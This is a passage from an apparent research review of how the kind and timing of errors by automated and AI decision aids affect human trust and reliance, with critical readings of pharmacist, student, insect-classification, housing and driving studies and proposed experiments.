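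These estimates are so uncertain because the number of wrong features was a property of the picture, and the study had only 16 correctly labelled pictures. A picture with two wrong features may also have been confusing in other ways. The comparison between the groups is more informative because both groups judged pictures from the same set. However, it comes from an exploratory analysis, and its *p* value is close to the usual cut-off.

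If the difference is real, being able to change a feature may help people see that a wrong feature doesn't always make the label wrong. Someone who notices that the model has missed a striped chest can correct that feature and find that the species stays the same. Without that option, the person knows only that part of the reasoning is faulty and may reject the whole answer. The classification error would then make people doubt a correct conclusion rather than accept a false one.

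Neither of these studies compares classification with recommendation. The participants' job was to label the items, so the model's label was also a suggested answer. If the model mislabelled a sparrow, it made a classification error and, in effect, a recommendation error. The same is true of much research on AI advice. The two errors can be separated only when the user has to decide both what the facts are and what to do about them.

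### An experiment that could decide the matter

A direct test could give two groups the same information in different words. Participants would learn the one correct response to ice on the wing and the one correct response to ice on the tail, then fly simulated approaches in which either could occur. One group's aid would display the condition ("ice on the wing"), and the other's would display the response ("lower the nose"). Both aids would be right on the same 80 of 100 approaches. Anyone who knew the correct responses could work out one message from the other, and acting on an error would lead to the same wrong response and the same loss of points in both groups.

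After each approach, all participants would learn the outcome and the true condition, so that both errors were equally easy to notice. They would then rate their trust, and the researchers would record whether they acted on the next message. Participants should not give their own answer before seeing the aid's, because the aid would then sometimes confirm their mistakes, which may have a separate effect on trust.

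Two further groups would use versions of the aids that never made errors. These are necessary because people may simply prefer one kind of message. The quantity of interest is:

extra loss from wrong recommendations = (trust in perfect command aid − trust in faulty command aid) − (trust in perfect status aid − trust in faulty status aid)

Suppose trust was 6.0 on a seven-point scale for the perfect command aid, 5.5 for the perfect status aid, and 4.5 for both faulty aids. Errors would then have lowered trust by 1.5 points for the command aid and 1.0 for the status aid. A study that tested only the faulty aids would have found no difference.

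The experiment would need about 350 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of trust of 0.3 standard deviations with one rating per person. Sarter and Schroeder had nine pilots per group, which may be enough to reveal a large effect on flying but not a modest effect on trust. Showing the sensor readings to half of each group would also test one proposed explanation, that commands lose more trust because they leave out the evidence. If that is right, the extra loss should be smaller among people who see the readings.

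This design tests whether the form of the message matters, but the advice is wrong only when the classification is wrong. A second experiment, to test whether people mind wrong advice more or less than a wrong classification, would need an aid that displays both messages. The classification would be wrong in one group and the advice in the other. Participants would have to report the condition as well as choose a response, with the same penalty for either mistake. They could see that the two messages disagreed, but would have to work out which was wrong.

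## What happens to trust when the system approves the user's own mistake?

An aid that checks a person's work can confirm a mistake the person has just made. This error, called incorrect reassurance, is a kind of miss, because the aid fails to flag a problem. When a scanner misses a bomb, the airport screener has not yet passed the bag, but a user who receives incorrect reassurance has already given the wrong answer. In an experiment with students, incorrect reassurance lowered trust more than any other error. The evidence from pharmacists is mixed, and little of it concerns their own mistakes.

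### Five patterns instead of four outcomes

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, use the example of a pharmacist who should fill a bottle with drug X but fills it with drug Z. An AI system then scans the pills to identify them. If it misreads Z as a third drug, Y, it still correctly flags the bottle, because the patient doesn't need Y either. If it misreads Z as X, it approves the bottle, and the patient may receive the wrong drug.

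The pharmacist's work and the aid's reading can combine in five ways.

| Drug in the bottle | Aid's reading | Aid's response | Outcome in signal detection theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (right) | X | Approves | Correct rejection |
| X (right) | Y | Flags | False alarm |
| Z (wrong) | Z | Flags | Hit |
| Z (wrong) | Y | Flags | Hit |
| Z (wrong) | X | Approves | Miss |

Kim and colleagues call the fourth pattern "simply incorrect" and the fifth "incorrect reassurance". Both start with a wrong classification, but only incorrect reassurance leads to wrong advice. Signal detection theory counts the simply incorrect reading as a success because its only criterion is whether the aid raised a flag when something was wrong.

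A pill-checking aid is probably most likely to fail where the pharmacist has failed too, because it tends to confuse drugs that look alike and people presumably mix up the same ones. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, used a model that can recognise 352 drugs and is normally right 98.5% of the time. In the study's images, 93% of its errors confused drugs of the same colour and shape. Incorrect reassurance would be extremely rare if the errors were spread evenly over the other 351 drugs, because the model would then mistake a wrongly filled bottle for the prescribed drug only about once in 23,000 times.

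### Students matching rotated shapes

Kim and colleagues' 2023 experiment used a task that allows many wrong answers. Thirty-five students each completed 60 trials. In each, they saw a picture of a three-dimensional object and had 15 seconds to find the same object, rotated, among five options. After they rated their confidence, an AI system displayed the object it had recognised in the option they chose. They then pressed "I was right" or "I was wrong", saw the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI system on a sliding scale. Both the first answer and the final one earned or lost points, which counted towards a cash bonus.

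The aid recognised the chosen object correctly on 70% of trials and incorrectly on 20%. On the other 10%, it displayed the target object regardless of what the student had chosen. This display was correct when the student had chosen the target, but it wrongly reassured students who had chosen a different object.

The results below are for trials on which the student's first answer was wrong.

| | Simply incorrect | Incorrect reassurance |
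|---|---|---|
| Change in trust | −0.8 | −7.0 |
| Correct final answers | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time to final answer | 4.8 s | 3.3 s |
| Confidence in first answer (0–100) | 42.6 | 52.0 |

On these trials, the correct final answer was "I was wrong". After the system incorrectly reassured them, students stood by their mistake about three-quarters of the time, and they decided faster.

Simply incorrect outputs barely reduced trust, even though the aid had misidentified the object. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger loss of trust after incorrect reassurance to outcome bias, since students more often ended those trials with a wrong answer. But simply incorrect outputs also gave better advice. They displayed an object other than the target, which correctly suggested that the student had made a mistake.

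False alarms help separate the effect of reassurance from that of bad advice. In a false alarm, a student who had chosen correctly then saw a different object, and so received wrong advice without reassurance. According to the abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, false alarms caused the second largest fall in trust, after incorrect reassurance. Bad advice therefore probably accounts for part of the gap, and reassurance may add to it. The paper doesn't report how much further trust fell after incorrect reassurance than after a false alarm, or whether the difference was significant.

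Incorrect reassurance, in which the aid approves a student's mistake, reduced trust the most. This is surprising because in some experiments errors on easy tasks reduced trust more than errors on hard ones, and a student who has just made the same mistake as the aid has good reason to think the task was hard and forgive the aid.

The averages for incorrect reassurance come from few trials. The aid automatically displayed the target on only about six of each student's 60 trials, and this was reassurance only when the student had already chosen wrongly. Four students never experienced it, and many others probably experienced it only a few times. Students were also more confident in the mistakes that the aid then confirmed, although this difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.074). Greater confidence could have made them more likely to keep their answer, whatever the aid displayed.

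The statistics also have problems. The paper's text gives the gap in trust as 8.98 points, but the averages in its table differ by only 6.2. The smaller figure is probably correct, because the table's averages and standard deviations reproduce the reported *F* value of 8.57 almost exactly. That calculation treats the 35 averages for one pattern and the 31 for the other as coming from different people, but the same students supplied both. A test that compared each student's two averages might give a stronger or a weaker result.

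*Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kim, Lester and Yang, 2025) also examines how the type of AI error affects trust and performance. Kim and colleagues (2026) list it among studies that used simplified tasks and non-expert participants. Unlike such participants, pharmacists are trained to catch mistakes and have a professional responsibility to do so.

### Pharmacists checking filled bottles

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Of the 100 bottles they checked with AI help, 24 contained the wrong drug. The AI rejected 22 of these and approved two. Of the 76 correctly filled bottles, it approved 60 and rejected 16. After each decision, the pharmacists learned whether the bottle had been filled correctly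 and rated their trust in the AI.

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) report the pharmacists' decisions in the same experiment and note that three of the 22 justified rejections came from readings that were simply incorrect. The AI therefore identified 79 bottles correctly but gave the right advice on 82, so its score depends on whether researchers count readings or advice.

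Every pharmacist saw four checkboxes that compared the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet) with those of the prescribed drug. Half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions by the AI, in which a solid green bar meant high confidence and a spread of colours meant uncertainty.

Across all 30 pharmacists, trust fell about half a standard deviation further when the AI approved a wrong drug than when it rejected a right one. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation among those who saw the histogram and not significant among those who didn't (*p* = 0.255). Kim and colleagues suggest that the histogram made a wrong approval look like a confident error, which people may find harder to forgive.

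The histogram also sometimes lowered trust when the AI was right. After the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists without the histogram and fell among those who had it. In 16 of these 22 cases, the histogram showed a wide spread, and some pharmacists said this made them less confident or less trusting. Even so, pharmacists with the histogram trusted the AI more at the end of the session, though this result is only just significant, and only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04).

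The comparison between the two errors is also weak because each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, and everyone saw the same bottles in the same order. If either bottle was unusual, or appeared when trust was especially likely to fall, that could explain much of the difference.

More importantly, the AI was not approving the pharmacists' own mistakes, because they hadn't filled the bottles and they saw the AI's advice before they answered. The experiment therefore compares ordinary misses with false alarms, although in a setting where a miss could harm a patient.

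The pharmacists usually caught the wrong drug even when the AI had approved it. Lester and colleagues found that they rejected it 83.3% of the time with the histogram (25 of 30) and 76.7% of the time without it (23 of 30). Pharmacists working without AI rejected 81.2% of wrongly filled bottles. The students did far worse after incorrect reassurance, but their figure covers only trials they had already got wrong once.

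False alarms seem to have harmed the pharmacists' decisions more than wrong approvals did. When the AI wrongly rejected a bottle, pharmacists correctly accepted it 86.2% of the time with the histogram and 81.2% without it, compared with 94.6% for correctly filled bottles when they had no AI. This comparison is approximate because the trials without AI used different bottles. But trust fell more after wrong approvals, perhaps because the pharmacists were thinking about what could have happened to a patient, even when they had caught the mistake themselves. One said that false alarms reduced trust less because AI should serve as a precaution.

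In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked eye movements in the same experiment and report that wrong advice also made the pharmacists look longer at the photographs. This may not conflict with the students' faster decisions after incorrect reassurance, because Tsai and colleagues combined incorrect reassurance with false alarms, which give people a reason to look again and made up 16 of the 18 cases.

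### Advice before or after the pharmacist's own check

The 2026 study comes closer to testing incorrect reassurance among experts. Fifty pharmacists did a similar task under two arrangements, with 100 bottles in each. In one, the AI's checkboxes were visible from the start. In the other, the pharmacist decided first and was prompted to confirm or change the decision only if the AI's assessment differed. If the two matched, nothing appeared until the feedback, which stated whether the pharmacist and the AI had been right. When both made the same mistake, the lack of a prompt could therefore falsely reassure the pharmacist.

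The average changes in trust after the AI's errors were as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Arrangement | Right drug in the bottle | Wrong drug in the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice visible from the start | −16.0 | −12.8 |
| Pharmacist right, AI objects | −18.1 | −9.0 |
| Pharmacist wrong, AI silently agrees | −11.1 | −11.5 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that, for correctly filled bottles, trust fell most when the AI objected to a pharmacist's correct decision to accept the bottle. It fell significantly less when the same wrong advice was visible from the start, or when the pharmacist wrongly rejected the bottle and the AI silently agreed. Kim and colleagues suggest that a false objection is more noticeable, and that pharmacists share the blame when both they and the AI are wrong.

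The idea of shared blame fits the table but not the students' results, in which the aid reduced trust the most when it agreed with a mistake. The results may differ because of how the aid agreed. The students saw a picture that appeared to confirm their answer and then had to make a final choice. The pharmacists saw nothing when the AI agreed, so it did not encourage them to stand by their mistake. An objection also interrupted the pharmacists' work, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of interruption and disagreement.

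The table also shows that incorrect reassurance is not always a miss. A pharmacist can mistakenly accept the wrong drug or reject the right one, and the AI can silently agree with either mistake. Trust fell by about 11 points on average in both cases, but these averages come from only 51 trials in total, because the pharmacists and the AI seldom made the same mistake.

The paper seems to have swapped the trial counts for the two kinds of AI error. For the condition in which advice was visible from the start, it lists 76 wrong rejections and 800 wrong approvals, but the design called for 16 wrong rejections per pharmacist, or 800 in total. If the averages were also swapped, the study's main finding would be about wrong approvals instead of wrong rejections. That is unlikely, because the confidence intervals reported for wrong rejections are about as wide as 800 trials would produce and far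 too narrow for 76.

### Whether false alarms cost the most trust

These studies are evidence against a general rule that false alarms reduce trust more than misses. In the student experiment, incorrect reassurance, which was always a miss, reduced trust more than a false alarm did. Misses also reduced trust more in the 2025 pharmacist study, at least among those who saw the histogram. In the 2026 study, trust fell more on average after false alarms when the AI's advice was visible from the start, but the paper reports no direct test of that difference.

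In all three experiments, participants learned the correct answer after every trial, so they didn't have to notice misses on their own. False alarms may seem to reduce trust more than misses in ordinary alarm tasks only because they are easier to notice. If so, the difference should shrink or disappear when people receive feedback, as it did in two of these experiments. The drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues, which made the two errors equally noticeable, also found no greater loss of trust after false alarms than after misses.

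The pharmacist studies measured how much trust fell after each error, not the total loss over a session. In the 2025 study, each pharmacist saw eight times as many false alarms as misses, so the false alarms could have lowered trust more in total even though each one lowered it less. Misses may also have been more surprising because they were rarer, which could explain part of the larger fall after each one.

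Results for incorrect reassurance also don't necessarily apply to every miss. An operator who notices a danger that an alarm missed may lose trust in the alarm but still feel competent. A student who learns that the aid confirmed a wrong answer discovers their own mistake as well as the aid's, and may blame the aid for not preventing theirs. To tell whether reassurance itself lowers trust, an experiment would need to compare misses that occur before people commit to an answer with misses that occur afterward, while keeping the consequences the same.

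### When nobody reveals the mistake

Outside experiments, people often receive no feedback, and an aid's approval makes them less likely to discover their own mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors in the study.

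Rosbach and colleagues looked for a similar effect among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's earlier mistake, the expert's new estimate tended to be closer to the AI's. Some of this would happen without any influence from the AI, because an expert who repeated the earlier estimate would also be close to the AI's. But the experts' confidence also generally rose when the AI agreed with their earlier judgement, which suggests they took the agreement as evidence that they were right.

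Time pressure made the experts follow the AI more overall, but their acceptance of its estimates was less strongly linked to whether the AI agreed with their earlier mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen that link.

Without feedback, people may not lose trust even in an adviser that is always wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with advisers. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only when they learned the correct answers. Otherwise, a model that had so far always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right.

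Incorrect reassurance could even raise trust if the mistake stays hidden. In the 2026 pharmacist study, trust rose by almost two points on average when the AI silently agreed with a correct decision, which the pharmacists knew was correct from the feedback. Without that feedback, a pharmacist would see the same silent agreement whether the bottle contained the right drug or the wrong one, so trust could rise in either case.

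## Does an early error cost more trust than a late one?

In some experiments, early errors reduced trust more than late ones did, and in others the reverse was true. Psychologists call giving more weight to early information a primacy effect and giving more weight to the latest information a recency effect, but these terms only describe the results and don't explain them.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things at different times. The experiments that found early errors more damaging to trust mostly followed people through a whole task, while those that found late errors more damaging mostly compared one overall trust score per person.

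### Four ways to compare an early error with a late one

An early error may damage trust more than a late one on one measure and less on another. Suppose an aid makes one error in 14 trials, on the first trial for one user and on the last for another. A researcher can compare how far each user's trust falls right after the error, how long it stays low, its average over the session, or its level at the end.

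Two of the measures tend to make one error look worse than the other, even if both users react to an error in exactly the same way. Average trust tends to make the early error look worse because the user with the late error spends 13 trials with an aid that has never failed, which raises that user's average. The final rating tends to make the late error look worse because that user gives it just after the failure, while the user with the early error has seen 13 correct answers since.

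A fairer comparison follows both users for the same number of trials after the error. It also needs a group that sees no errors, because trust in a good system often grows with use. If early-error and late-error users each rate their trust one point lower than error-free users at the same stage, timing has made no difference, even if the late-error users give higher ratings than the early-error users.

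### Acting on advice after an error

The clearest evidence that early errors do more harm comes from people's behaviour. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which a predictive algorithm made a substantial error, either soon after people started using it or after long use. The early error led to a large and lasting fall in dependence (which the paper calls "reliance"). The late error led to a smaller fall, and people soon went back to using the algorithm. Because the researchers observed behaviour after both errors, this result avoids the main problem with final ratings.

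Timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the predictions, so the same early error may matter a great deal in one program and very little in another. Perhaps people who can only accept or reject a prediction respond to early errors by rejecting everything, while people who can choose how much weight to give it just use it a little less.

A summary of this research in Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes the loss as one of trust, but the original paper's abstract reports only dependence. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) measured both trust and dependence in *The Trust Recovery Journey*. Their 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Rated trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, and recovered quickly in both cases. Use of the advice fell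 significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

In both papers, early errors reduced dependence more than late ones, but the papers differ on how long the effect lasts. The evidence from the legal cases is a little weaker than it seems, because a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another don't establish that the two falls differed. That would require a statistical test comparing them directly.

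Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), considers the legal experiment alongside a longer one, in which people planned deliveries with an AI system in four sessions over two weeks. Kahr concludes that some first experiences can anchor people's behaviour, leading them to rely on the system too much or too little for a time. People also became more tolerant of a system's errors as they became more familiar with it, though Kahr notes that this tolerance may not always be appropriate. A user who overlooks a late error because of the system's long good record is right to do so only if the error was a one-off rather than a sign that the system has started to fail.

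Two other experiments found little sign that timing affects dependence. Mesters, in *When the AI is wrong* (2025), describes a student project in Berlin with 197 online participants. They estimated what percentage of an image was orange, which represented the amount of a reactive substance in a container at a chemical plant. They then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. Only 10% of the AI's estimates were faulty, and these came either early or late. The weight people gave the advice did not differ significantly between the groups, although Mesters had predicted that early errors would reduce dependence more.

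Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors. Some presumably did, because trust ratings differed between the two groups. The errors may have been noticeable enough to affect people's opinion of the system but not how they used it.

The other experiment, reported in *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), lasted a week. In it, 201 people took part in three sessions, each two days apart. In every session they searched twice for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, with a small bonus for finding it. They could check the houses themselves or press a button to see which one an "intelligent system" recommended. The system was either always right or always wrong within a session, and eight groups covered every possible sequence over the three sessions.

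The published usage figures allow a comparison that the paper doesn't make. At the start of the third session, before any new advice had appeared, two groups had completed a session with wrong advice and then one with right advice, and two others had completed them in the reverse order. The figures below combine the groups with the same history.

| First two sessions | People | Opened the system's advice in their very first search | Opened it in the first search of session three |
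|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 52 | 69% | 65% |
| Right, then wrong | 50 | 70% | 58% |

People who had a bad first session were slightly more willing to consult the system two sessions later than people who hadn't, so the figures don't support the idea that a bad start does lasting damage. But with only 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference this small, and some people never opened the advice and so didn't know it had been wrong.

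### Ratings during use

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested two extreme orderings of errors. Participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals that a simulated classifier had labelled, 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Half saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. Of the 111 people in the analysis, 55 had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

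Order made a large difference to the experts' trust. Those who saw the errors first had lower average trust than any other group. Their trust started low and rose only slightly, even though the last 19 labels were all correct. Experts who saw the correct labels first started with high trust, which fell when the errors appeared.

For novices, order did not significantly affect average trust or how much it changed. Nobody told participants which labels were wrong, so novices could not easily tell the good half of the session from the bad half. They trusted the classifier more than the experts did and greatly overestimated its accuracy. An early error can create a bad first impression only if the user notices it.

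The averages overstate the experts' bias. Even a user whose rating always equaled the share of labels that had been right so far would produce a large gap too.

| Pictures seen | Correct labels first | Wrong labels first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 15 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 25 | 76% | 16% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 35 | 54% | 40% |
| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Average of the eight ratings | 80% | 17% |

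The averages of the two columns are 63 percentage points apart, even though both columns end at the same value and nobody in this example gives special weight to first impressions.

The results from the end of the session are better evidence for primacy, because by then all participants had seen the same 40 pictures. Experts who had seen the errors first estimated the classifier's overall accuracy as significantly lower than those who had seen them last. The difference can't come from counting errors, since both groups had seen the same number, or from recency, since the group with the lower estimates had just seen 19 correct labels in a row. On a trust questionnaire given at the same point, the effect of order narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055).

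The experts' comments were consistent with this. Of the 28 who saw the correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only eight wrote that it had risen, and 11 said they had never trusted the system. One noticed that the labels had improved but thought the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. However, few real systems start with 21 consecutive failures, and a person's response to that may not predict their response to a single early mistake.

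Tolmeijer's house hunters also rated their trust after each session, using the 12-item checklist. Tolmeijer and colleagues compared each group's average over the three sessions. Among groups that had one accurate session, trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last (*p* = 0.013). The group whose accurate session came in the middle did not differ significantly from either. Among groups that had two accurate sessions, order made no significant difference.

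Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions are highly influential. Their evidence is mostly the one significant comparison, which has the same problem as the insect averages. A user who kept count would rate the system at 100%, 50% and 33% if its only good session came first, and at 0%, 0% and 33% if it came last. But counting would also produce a gap between the groups with two good sessions, and the researchers found no gap there. When the system failed in the first session and worked in the next two, users' trust rose after each good session, so the bad start did not prevent recovery.

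In a driving simulator, an early failure seems to have kept trust from growing. In *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) had 61 people ride in an automated car on a motorway for about 35 minutes. Either one minute into the ride or shortly before the end, the lane markings disappeared and the car zigzagged, drifting up to 1.2 metres sideways. Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 ten times during the ride.

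Coloured lights in the cockpit showed drivers whether the car had detected a problem. The lights were always accurate for half of the drivers. For the others, the lights gave four false alerts and missed two real events, although the car handled those events correctly.

Among drivers with accurate lights, those who experienced the zigzag late gave ratings 7.65 points higher on average than those who experienced it early. Again, the late group gave most of its ratings before anything had gone wrong. Manchon and colleagues did not find this gap among drivers with faulty lights, possibly because the late group in that condition had already seen the lights fail before the zigzag.

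Trust dropped at the zigzag in both groups. In the statistical model, trust ratings at that moment were below those for normal driving by about 17 points in the early group and 26 in the late group. The paper reports no test of that difference, but drivers who had built up trust for half an hour may have had more trust to lose. The early group regained some trust by its next rating, six minutes later, but its trust then stopped rising, even though the car dealt properly with roadworks, a slow lorry and a deer. The late group's trust kept rising through the same events.

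Drivers also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the ride, and combining the published averages for each subgroup gives the following result.

| Zigzag | Trust before the ride | Trust after the ride |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 59 | 70 |
| Late | 60 | 77 |

(The paper gives one subgroup's final average as 94, which is impossible given the quartiles printed beside it, so the table uses 86, the approximate value the quartiles allow.) The late group trusted the car more at the end than the early group did, even though the late group had just seen it zigzag. A recency effect would produce the opposite. But with about 30 drivers in each group and widely varying scores, the seven-point difference could easily be chance.

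### One score for the whole experience

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment in which late errors reduced trust more than early ones. The 364 participants imagined that they were military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting children on social media. For each of 14 images, they said whether they agreed with an AI system's classification and then learned the correct answer. The system made at most one mistake, always a false alarm, which came on the first image, the last or one in between. A separate group of 117 people had judged beforehand which mistakes were severe.

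Participants rated their trust once, after the last image. The questionnaire had 12 statements on a five-point scale.

| | Error on first image | Error on last image | Error in between | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Mild error | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |
| Average | 3.11 | 3.01 | 3.16 | 3.33 |

Average trust differed by only 0.10 between groups that saw an error on the first image and groups that saw one on the last. The two groups that saw no error differed by more, 3.40 against 3.26, although they were distinguished only by the label "severe" or "mild" for an error that never occurred. A single mild error did not visibly lower trust at any point in the sequence. Any effect of timing must therefore come from severe errors, for which trust was 0.26 lower when the error came last.

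Freel and colleagues stress that a severe error on the last image damaged trust most, particularly in the military task. To support this, they list comparisons of that condition with mild errors or no error. None of these compares errors of the same severity on the first and last images. For example, a mild first error and a severe last error differ in both timing and severity, so comparing them can't show whether timing or severity lowered trust.

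A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, with about 45 people in each group, gives a *p* value of about 0.06 for the difference of 0.26 between early and late severe errors. This value is not corrected for multiple comparisons, although Freel and colleagues corrected all their other contrasts.

They also report that timing still mattered when they left out the groups that saw no error (*p* = 0.047), but this test may not cover everyone. The paper's main statistical table lists a figure of 195 for the overall average, where 364 ratings of about 3 should give roughly 3,600. This suggests that the software tested timing only within one reference group, such as severe errors in the military task. The test without the no-error groups has the same limitation if it used the same settings. A test on the three averages in the bottom row, 3.11, 3.01 and 3.16, gives a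 *p* value of about 0.24.

The remaining finding, which is plausible but uncertain, is that a severe error reduces trust more if it is the last thing people see before they rate the system. Participants' comments help explain why. One person in the social media task dismissed the system after its first answer, then changed their mind as it got everything else right. People who saw the error last saw no correct answers afterward that might have changed their minds.

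Mesters found a similar pattern in the orange-pixel task, where people rated the AI system as significantly less trustworthy after late errors than after early ones. Mesters had predicted the opposite, so is less likely to have gone looking for this result. Participants gave the advice similar weight whichever group they were in, so late errors lowered their opinion of the system without detectably changing their behaviour.

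Automated systems often make several errors in a row. In 2023, Wang, Lu and colleagues tested whether the timing of such a run affects trust. Participants used an automated system that read CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to tell people from programs. The run of errors came early, in the middle, late or not at all, but the system's average reliability was the same in every condition. Runs lowered overall trust, and people who saw a late run trusted the system significantly less than people who saw no run.

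Wang and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A run of errors at any point would create a bad moment, and a late run would also make the ending bad. But the key result compares a late run with no run. Showing that late runs are worse than early ones would require comparing the two directly, and the abstract doesn't report a difference between them.

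Research on robots is similarly divided. Freel and colleagues describe two experiments with opposite results. Alessandra Rossi and colleagues (2017) found that a robot's severe errors affected trust more at the start of an interaction than at the end. Matthew Luebbers and colleagues (2024) found that a robot's failure at the end of a task lowered trust and perceived competence more than a failure at the start or in the middle. Luebbers's team measured trust after the experiment, so the late failure was also the most recent.

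Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, varied when a robot's autonomous control became unreliable. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, when and how often they switched between control modes, and how well they thought they had performed. People's trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A failure, early or late, might therefore reduce trust more if it also makes users feel they have done badly. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite later work by Desai and colleagues in which early unreliability reduced trust more than late unreliability did.

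### How far the method explains the conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from when the studies measured trust. Freel's participants rated the system immediately after a late error, as Luebbers's appear to have done, and both studies suggest that late errors reduce trust more. The insect, housing and driving studies compared average trust over periods that included long stretches before the late errors happened, and all three at least partly suggest that early errors reduce trust more. Some of the studies might have reached the opposite conclusion if they had used the other method.

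It doesn't explain every result. Nourani's experts estimated the classifier's accuracy at the end, and early errors still affected their estimates more than late ones. The drivers' final questionnaires show a similar tendency. Both experiments started worse than Freel's. The experts saw the classifier fail on more than half of the session before it got anything right, and the drivers' car swerved a minute after they had handed over control. Freel's participants saw one wrong label and then 13 right ones. Perhaps later success can make up for a single early mistake but not fully for a very bad start. Tolmeijer's housing study is loosely consistent with this. The order of sessions affected average trust when two of the three were bad but made no significant difference when only one was. Because the study varied whole sessions of bad advice rather than single mistakes, the explanation is still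 a conjecture.

The effect of timing also depends on what is measured. In *When Algorithms Err* and in the legal cases, early errors affected whether people used advice more than late errors did. The evidence that late errors are worse comes only from ratings. Mesters ran the one experiment that found this effect on ratings and also measured dependence, and found no difference in dependence. A designer who wants to know whether people will keep using a system after a failure should therefore worry more about early errors, at least if users can't adjust how they use its output. A company that surveys its customers at the end of a session may get lower ratings after late errors than after early ones.

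Neither bias is always a mistake. If a system's reliability is constant, errors on the first and last trials are equally good evidence about it, so their order should not affect a well-calibrated user's trust. If the system may be changing, because it learns from data or because conditions have shifted, its latest results are a better guide to what it will do next, and it makes sense to give a late error more weight. In Tolmeijer's housing task, for example, the system did change between sessions, and people who raised their trust after two good sessions were adapting to that change.

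A fair experiment would have people rate their trust and decide whether to follow the advice on each of, say, 60 trials. One group would see an error on trial 10, another on trial 40, and a third would see none. The researchers would then compare each error group with the error-free group over the 20 trials after its error. This would separate how far trust falls from how quickly it recovers, and it would give the effects of both errors the same time to fade. The researchers could also use the ratings to test whether one rule for how trust changes after each success and failure can produce both primacy and recency. *When Algorithms Err* and the legal experiment come closest to this design.

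| Study | Number and severity of errors | Measure | Moment of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Algorithms Err* | A substantial error, early or after long use | Dependence on predictions | After the error | Early error: large, lasting fall. Late error: smaller, brief fall. No significant effect of timing when users had more control |
| Kahr and colleagues | Occasional errors, early or late, in 14 legal cases | Trust ratings and use of advice | Repeatedly over the cases | Ratings fell after both and recovered. Use of advice fell significantly only after early errors |
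| Nourani and colleagues | 21 errors in 40 pictures, all first or all last | Trust ratings and estimated accuracy | Every five pictures, and at the end | Early errors worse among experts. No significant effect on novices' trust ratings |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Up to three sessions of wrong advice out of three | 12-item trust checklist | After each session | One good session: higher average trust when it came first than last. Two good sessions: no effect of order |
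| Manchon and colleagues | One dangerous zigzag, early or late | Single trust question | Ten times during the ride | Average trust 7.65 points lower with an early zigzag, but only with accurate lights |
| Freel and colleagues | At most one false alarm in 14 images, mild or severe | 12-item trust questionnaire | Once, after the last image | Severe errors: 2.98 when first, 2.72 when last. Mild errors: 3.24 and 3.30. No direct test of either difference |
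| Wang and colleagues | A run of errors early, midway, late or absent, at equal average reliability | Overall trust | Over the task as a whole | Significantly lower after a late run than with no run |
| Mesters | 10% faulty advice, early or late | Trust questionnaire and weight of advice | One score per person on each | Lower trust after late errors. No significant difference in weight of advice |

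## How does trust move from one trial to the next, and does that explain the conflict over timing?

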